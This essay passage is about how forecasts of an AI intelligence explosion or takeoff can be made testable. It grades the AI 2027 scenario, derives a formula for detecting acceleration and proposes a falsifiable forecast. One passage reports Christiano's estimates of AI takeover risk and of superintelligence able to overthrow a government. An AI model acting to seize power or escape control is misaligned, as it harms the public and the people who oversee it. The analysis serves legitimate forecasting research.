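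Better evidence would be a speedup that keeps growing while staff and compute grow at their usual rates. If the pace rose from 1.9 times the old rate to 3 and then 5 times under those conditions, a feedback loop of fixed strength below the threshold would be an unlikely explanation. If the pace settled at 1.9 times the old rate, that would suggest a loop that amplifies progress without sustaining itself. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, but it didn't publish enough to tell these cases apart.

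Anthropic may also change the feedback loop before anyone has measured it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each generation took three months and could not start until the wait was over, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15%, and a 90-day wait would double it. Amodei said that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, but might be able to soon.

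## What a takeoff forecast must specify

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026 because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. However those forecasts turn out, other people can learn from them only if the forecasters decided beforehand what would count as right or wrong. A takeoff forecast has to meet eight conditions, similar to those Kuznets set for theories about stages of economic growth.

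### Eight requirements

1. *The control quantity and its unit.* Nobody can tell whether something has reached a threshold without measuring it. The claim that a small gain in general intelligence could transform what AI achieves has no unit, so nobody can tell whether this year's gain was small.

2. *The threshold value, or a range.* Without one, a forecaster can call any amount of growth too little. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede this about the AI Futures Project's own model. It used METR's time horizons to predict an *Automated Coder*, an AI so good that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They didn't know what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

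3. *The causal steps.* A forecast can come true for the wrong reason. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line and get AI that outperforms human researchers by July or September 2027. If it arrives then, that won't show that a feedback loop produced it.

4. *What people should see before the crossing.* Early signs let others check the mechanism while they can still act. Fermi's team had a neutron reading for each layer of the reactor, but someone who predicts only that AI will eventually take off gives people nothing to check until it does.

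5. *What people should see afterwards, how large it will be, and when.* The summary of Christiano's recent lectures by Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, predicts "much faster" gains within a year or two. One reader might accept a pace 1.5 times the old one as much faster, and another might wait for five times.

6. *A rival model that expects something else.* *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion that year. It reached about $20 billion, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But an analyst who expected a booming industry and no intelligence explosion could have predicted the same.

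7. *Who measures, and with what data.* Both sides have to trust the figures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR gets access only at the companies' discretion. After METR published its redacted report on Anthropic, a sceptic complained that too much was missing, and METR's own Ajeya Cotra called for far more concrete evidence.

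8. *What result counts as failure.* This includes any exceptions. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Later that month, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before each new model could help to develop the next, and people could argue about whether that is substantial.

### Tests that a theory could hardly fail

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a theory gains little from passing a test it could hardly have failed. In a 1978 article, "Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks", he imagined a theory of the weather. If the theory correctly predicts that it will rain at some point in April, nobody is impressed. If it correctly predicts rain on exactly seven days, people may attribute the success to luck. But if it correctly predicts which seven days, they should start to take it seriously. Someone choosing seven of April's thirty days at random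 has about one chance in two million of getting them all right.

Meehl criticised psychologists who predicted only the direction of a difference, for example that one group would score higher than another. Two large groups almost never have exactly the same average, so with enough data even a worthless theory will get the direction right about half the time. Physicists often predict a particular value, so better measurements make their tests harder to pass.

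The forecast "AI progress will speed up" predicts only a direction. A result supports one view over its rival to the extent that it was more likely on that view. If believers in an explosion gave the result a 95% chance and sceptics gave it 90%, seeing it should raise the odds of an explosion by only about 6%. If believers gave it 50% and sceptics 5%, the odds should rise tenfold.

### How AI 2027 did

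*AI 2027* describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 and makes many dated predictions for the years before. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in February 2026, they found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary look at newer data.

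The individual results varied a lot. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure seems the fair grade for the forecast, because the graph was what readers saw in April 2025.

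Even the overall grade depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo's preferred methods, which combine categories of prediction, put progress at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%. At 65%, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. They moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing and staff to slow.

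The forecasters deserve credit for publishing predictions that could fail and then grading them. But most of the grades measure how steep the trend was in 2025 and hardly test the feedback loop. The measure closest to the loop, how much AI speeds up AI research, was behind schedule mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. On this point, they were comparing the forecast with their own later opinion.

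### When no takeoff comes

If 2028 ends without a takeoff, someone who believes in a threshold can reply that it lies further on. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects that reply. He argues mainly that AI models' average error has fallen smoothly while computing and data grew more than a millionfold. But a loop that hasn't yet reached its threshold would also produce smooth progress, so by Meehl's standard the smooth trend is little evidence for either side.

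His other evidence is no stronger. He reports that annual gains on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold, but the best models were already close to the maximum score and had little room to improve. He also points out that no explosion has happened in the sixty years since Good's article. For nearly all of that time AI did practically no AI research, so the control quantity stayed near zero, and the lack of an explosion is weak evidence about what would happen at higher levels.

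The reply is legitimate, then, but each time forecasters give it, they should lower their probability that a threshold lies within reach. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that there is no threshold in the next ten doublings of the control quantity, and spreads the other 50% evenly over those doublings. If the first five bring no takeoff, the chance that a threshold lies in the remaining five falls to a third (25/75). After nine doublings without takeoff, the chance that it lies in the tenth is 9%. A forecaster who still puts that chance at 50% should explain the extra confidence.

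Forecasters also lower thresholds. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, and his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New evidence can justify such a change, but the old forecast should still be graded. This is possible because the project keeps dated versions of its forecasts online.

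### How soon anyone could tell

Even an observer with perfect records would need time to tell acceleration from steady growth. Li and colleagues calculate how much in their model of randomly timed improvements. The observer sees when each improvement arrives and knows the starting rate. If growth is steady, improvements keep arriving at that rate on average. If it is accelerating, each one makes the next come faster by a fixed proportion. After *n* improvements, the observer decides once which is happening. The number needed is approximately

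n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the risk of error the observer will accept, which is the same for false alarms and missed accelerations. For a 5% risk, z is 1.645. The symbol ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the next. It equals (λ − β) × ln(1 + h), where h is the size of an improvement and λ and β are defined as in the basic model of AI research.

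Chan and colleagues' values give a λ − β of 0.39. If each improvement is 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372, so each improvement makes the next arrive about 3.8% faster. The first part of the formula comes to 3.19 and the second to 8.98, so the observer needs about 29 improvements. The exact answer is 30, because the risk of error is 5.4% after 29 improvements and 4.5% after 30.

Li and colleagues start from full automation, at a pace that would double software quality every 4.5 months. At first, a 10% improvement arrives about every 19 days, and the formula reaches infinity after 17.0 months on average. The thirtieth improvement arrives after 11.4 months. By then software is about 17 times better than at the start, improvements are arriving three times as often, and an average of 5.6 months remain before the formula reaches infinity. The table gives their exact results for other sizes, next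 to the formula's predictions.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed, by formula | Exact number | Months until the decision | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129.2 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 28.6 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 7.6 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 3.4 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The formula works well for small improvements but less well for large ones. If progress comes in a few big steps, the observer has almost no time left after deciding.

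Real observers are worse off because they see new models and test scores instead of every improvement. They also don't know the starting rate exactly. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that this raises the number of improvements needed by a factor of about 1.6. In the 10% case, that would mean about 45 improvements, with roughly three months left. If a forecaster says only that progress will accelerate, without giving a minimum acceleration, no test with a fixed number of improvements can work, because a slight enough acceleration looks like steady growth.

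In their variant with a deployment delay, software quality never reaches infinity, but growth is still extreme. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that is 100 times better than at the start would be 10,000 times better 6.4 months later, and 100 million times better 6.4 months after that. Forecasters should therefore predict how much software will improve by a given date, because a test that looks only for a singularity would miss this growth.

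Li and colleagues can express uncertainty about the date of the explosion in doubling times, because it stays proportional to the time left. If each improvement doubles software quality, the expected time to the explosion is 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is about 10 to 32 months when doublings take 4.5 months, and about two to seven months when they take one month. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready has to start while a doubling takes at least 5.6 months, which in this model is before full automation.

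All this assumes that the observer knows r. When Li and colleagues used a range of plausible values, r was above 1 in about 74% of cases. In those cases the median wait was 17 months, but 15% took more than five years. A missed date is therefore strong evidence against an r well above 1, but only weak evidence against an r just above 1.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, partly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

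By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would arrive before 2029. A company would rather have such a system alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 or more in November. METR then published a report from which Lifland and colleagues derived a factor of about 1.7. The forecast was a risky prediction in Meehl's sense, and it failed within three months because progress was faster than expected. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had also predicted a lower factor, 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

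All the update's authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. One of their methods keeps only the runs of the old model that match the factor of 1.7, which gives a median date of February 2027. If the runs must also match a factor of 1.2 for May, the date moves later.

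This method relies heavily on a model that had just failed. The runs it keeps were very unlikely under the model, and if the model is wrong about how acceleration builds up, they may not be a good guide to what follows. The 1.7 also depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move closer, but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, would put it much lower because he found slow progress on real tasks inside OpenAI.

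Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In a lecture reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months. He argues partly by analogy with mathematics, which he thinks advanced more in October, with AI's help, than in the previous decade. He thinks machine learning is similar enough to follow, though it is messier and depends more on computing.

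These forecasts concern different events, since an AI able to overthrow a government might never try. The one-in-three forecast is hard to score because there is no agreed way to recognise such an AI if it never tries. His 2018 definition of a slow takeoff now looks hard to satisfy. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled during 2028, the takeoff would count as fast under his definition, because output would not have doubled over an earlier four-year period.

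Suppose people could score Christiano's one-in-three forecast against a rival's 3%. If the event happens, the odds in Christiano's favour should rise elevenfold. If it doesn't, they should fall by about 31%. Mowshowitz makes much the same point in *AI #194*, where he argues that a quiet 2027 should reduce such forecasters' credibility somewhat but not discredit them. That is right for a single year, but if a forecaster repeats the one-in-three forecast every year, five years without the event should reduce those odds by about 85%.

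*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a survey from August 2025, has an example of a better question. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions, how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That requires a pace three times as fast. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

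The survey also asked what would change respondents' minds. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely move, to 20.5%. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would hardly affect either group, because many in both already expected them. Performance on month-long projects would therefore be useful to measure. But the two groups still disagreed strongly about the consequences of acceleration, and 18 people are too few for the exact figures to mean much. The question also relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge how capable models are, so it doesn't specify who would actually measure the result.

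### Five forecasts compared

| | Christiano's output doublings | Threshold in cognition | r model | Anthropic's policy | AI Futures, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control quantity | AI ability, no unit | General intelligence, no unit | Share of AI research done by AI | AI's help with research, no agreed unit | Effective compute |
| Threshold | None | None | Full automation, with r above 1 | Pace of progress doubles | Estimated, with several revisions |
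| Causal steps | Weaker AI has effects first | A small change in a mind has large effects | Complete | Partial | Complete |
| Before | Output doubles in four years | Nothing definite | Estimates of r above 1 | Pace rises towards double | Dated figures for pace and uplift |
| After | Output doubles in one year, no date | A leap, no size or date | Tenfold pace about 17 months after full automation | More acceleration, no size | 35–65% chance of automating white-collar work before 2028 |
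| Rival expects | The one-year doubling first | Steady progress | Slowing progress | Pace stays below double | No superhuman researcher in 2027 |
| Who measures | Statistical offices | Nobody | Economists, who disagree about r | Anthropic, with some outside review | The forecasters, using METR's and companies' figures |
| Failure | The one-year doubling comes first | None | No speed-up after full automation | None that outsiders can check | No superhuman researcher in 2027, unless companies slow down |

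Christiano's test has the clearest failure condition and uses public data, but it has no date. The r model has the best account of the mechanism, but nobody has agreed how to recognise full automation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, but there is no agreed way to recognise that point either. The AI Futures forecasts have dates, but the project defines its milestones by what a company would rather do, and no company is likely to face that choice.

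Anthropic's threshold is a safety rule rather than a forecast, so it matters less that it misses some of the requirements. The threshold in cognition meets hardly any of the requirements.

### A forecast that could fail

The forecast below is invented. Its author thinks the feedback loop will sustain itself by the end of 2027 and uses Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the threshold.

1. *Control quantity:* the rise in AI researchers' productivity for each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index, in per cent per point.
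2. *Threshold:* 15% per point, compared with about 9% for recent models.
3. *Causal steps:* better models add to research effort, the extra effort improves AI software, and the improved software produces better models.
4. *Before the crossing:* trials show a gain of at least 12% per point in June 2027 and at least 15% in December.
5. *After the crossing:* the best score on the index rises by at least 40 points during 2028, and by more in the second half of the year than in the first.
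6. *Rivals:* someone who expects the trend since 2024 to continue predicts about 14 points for 2028. Someone who thinks the pace has doubled once and will stay there predicts about 28, spread evenly over the year.
7. *Measurement:* three leading companies assign two-week research projects at random to staff with a newer or an older model, and count time spent waiting for experiments. An outside auditor checks the trials and publishes the results, along with each company's growth in chips and staff. Epoch chooses the tests for the index in advance, including some on which the best models of 2027 score below 20%.
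8. *Failure:* the forecast is false if any figure in points 4 or 5 falls short, or if the companies' chips grew more than 3.3-fold or their research staff more than 2.4-fold in 2028. It lapses only if all three companies stop training new models for more than 60 days that year. The auditor announces the result by 31 January 2029.

The forecast could fail as early as the summer of 2027, when the auditor reports the first trial. Its author set the threshold at 40 points, the smallest acceleration they agree to be judged on. A more cautious author could set it at 32, but progress might reach 32 in an ordinary good year even if a rival's forecast of 28 is right.
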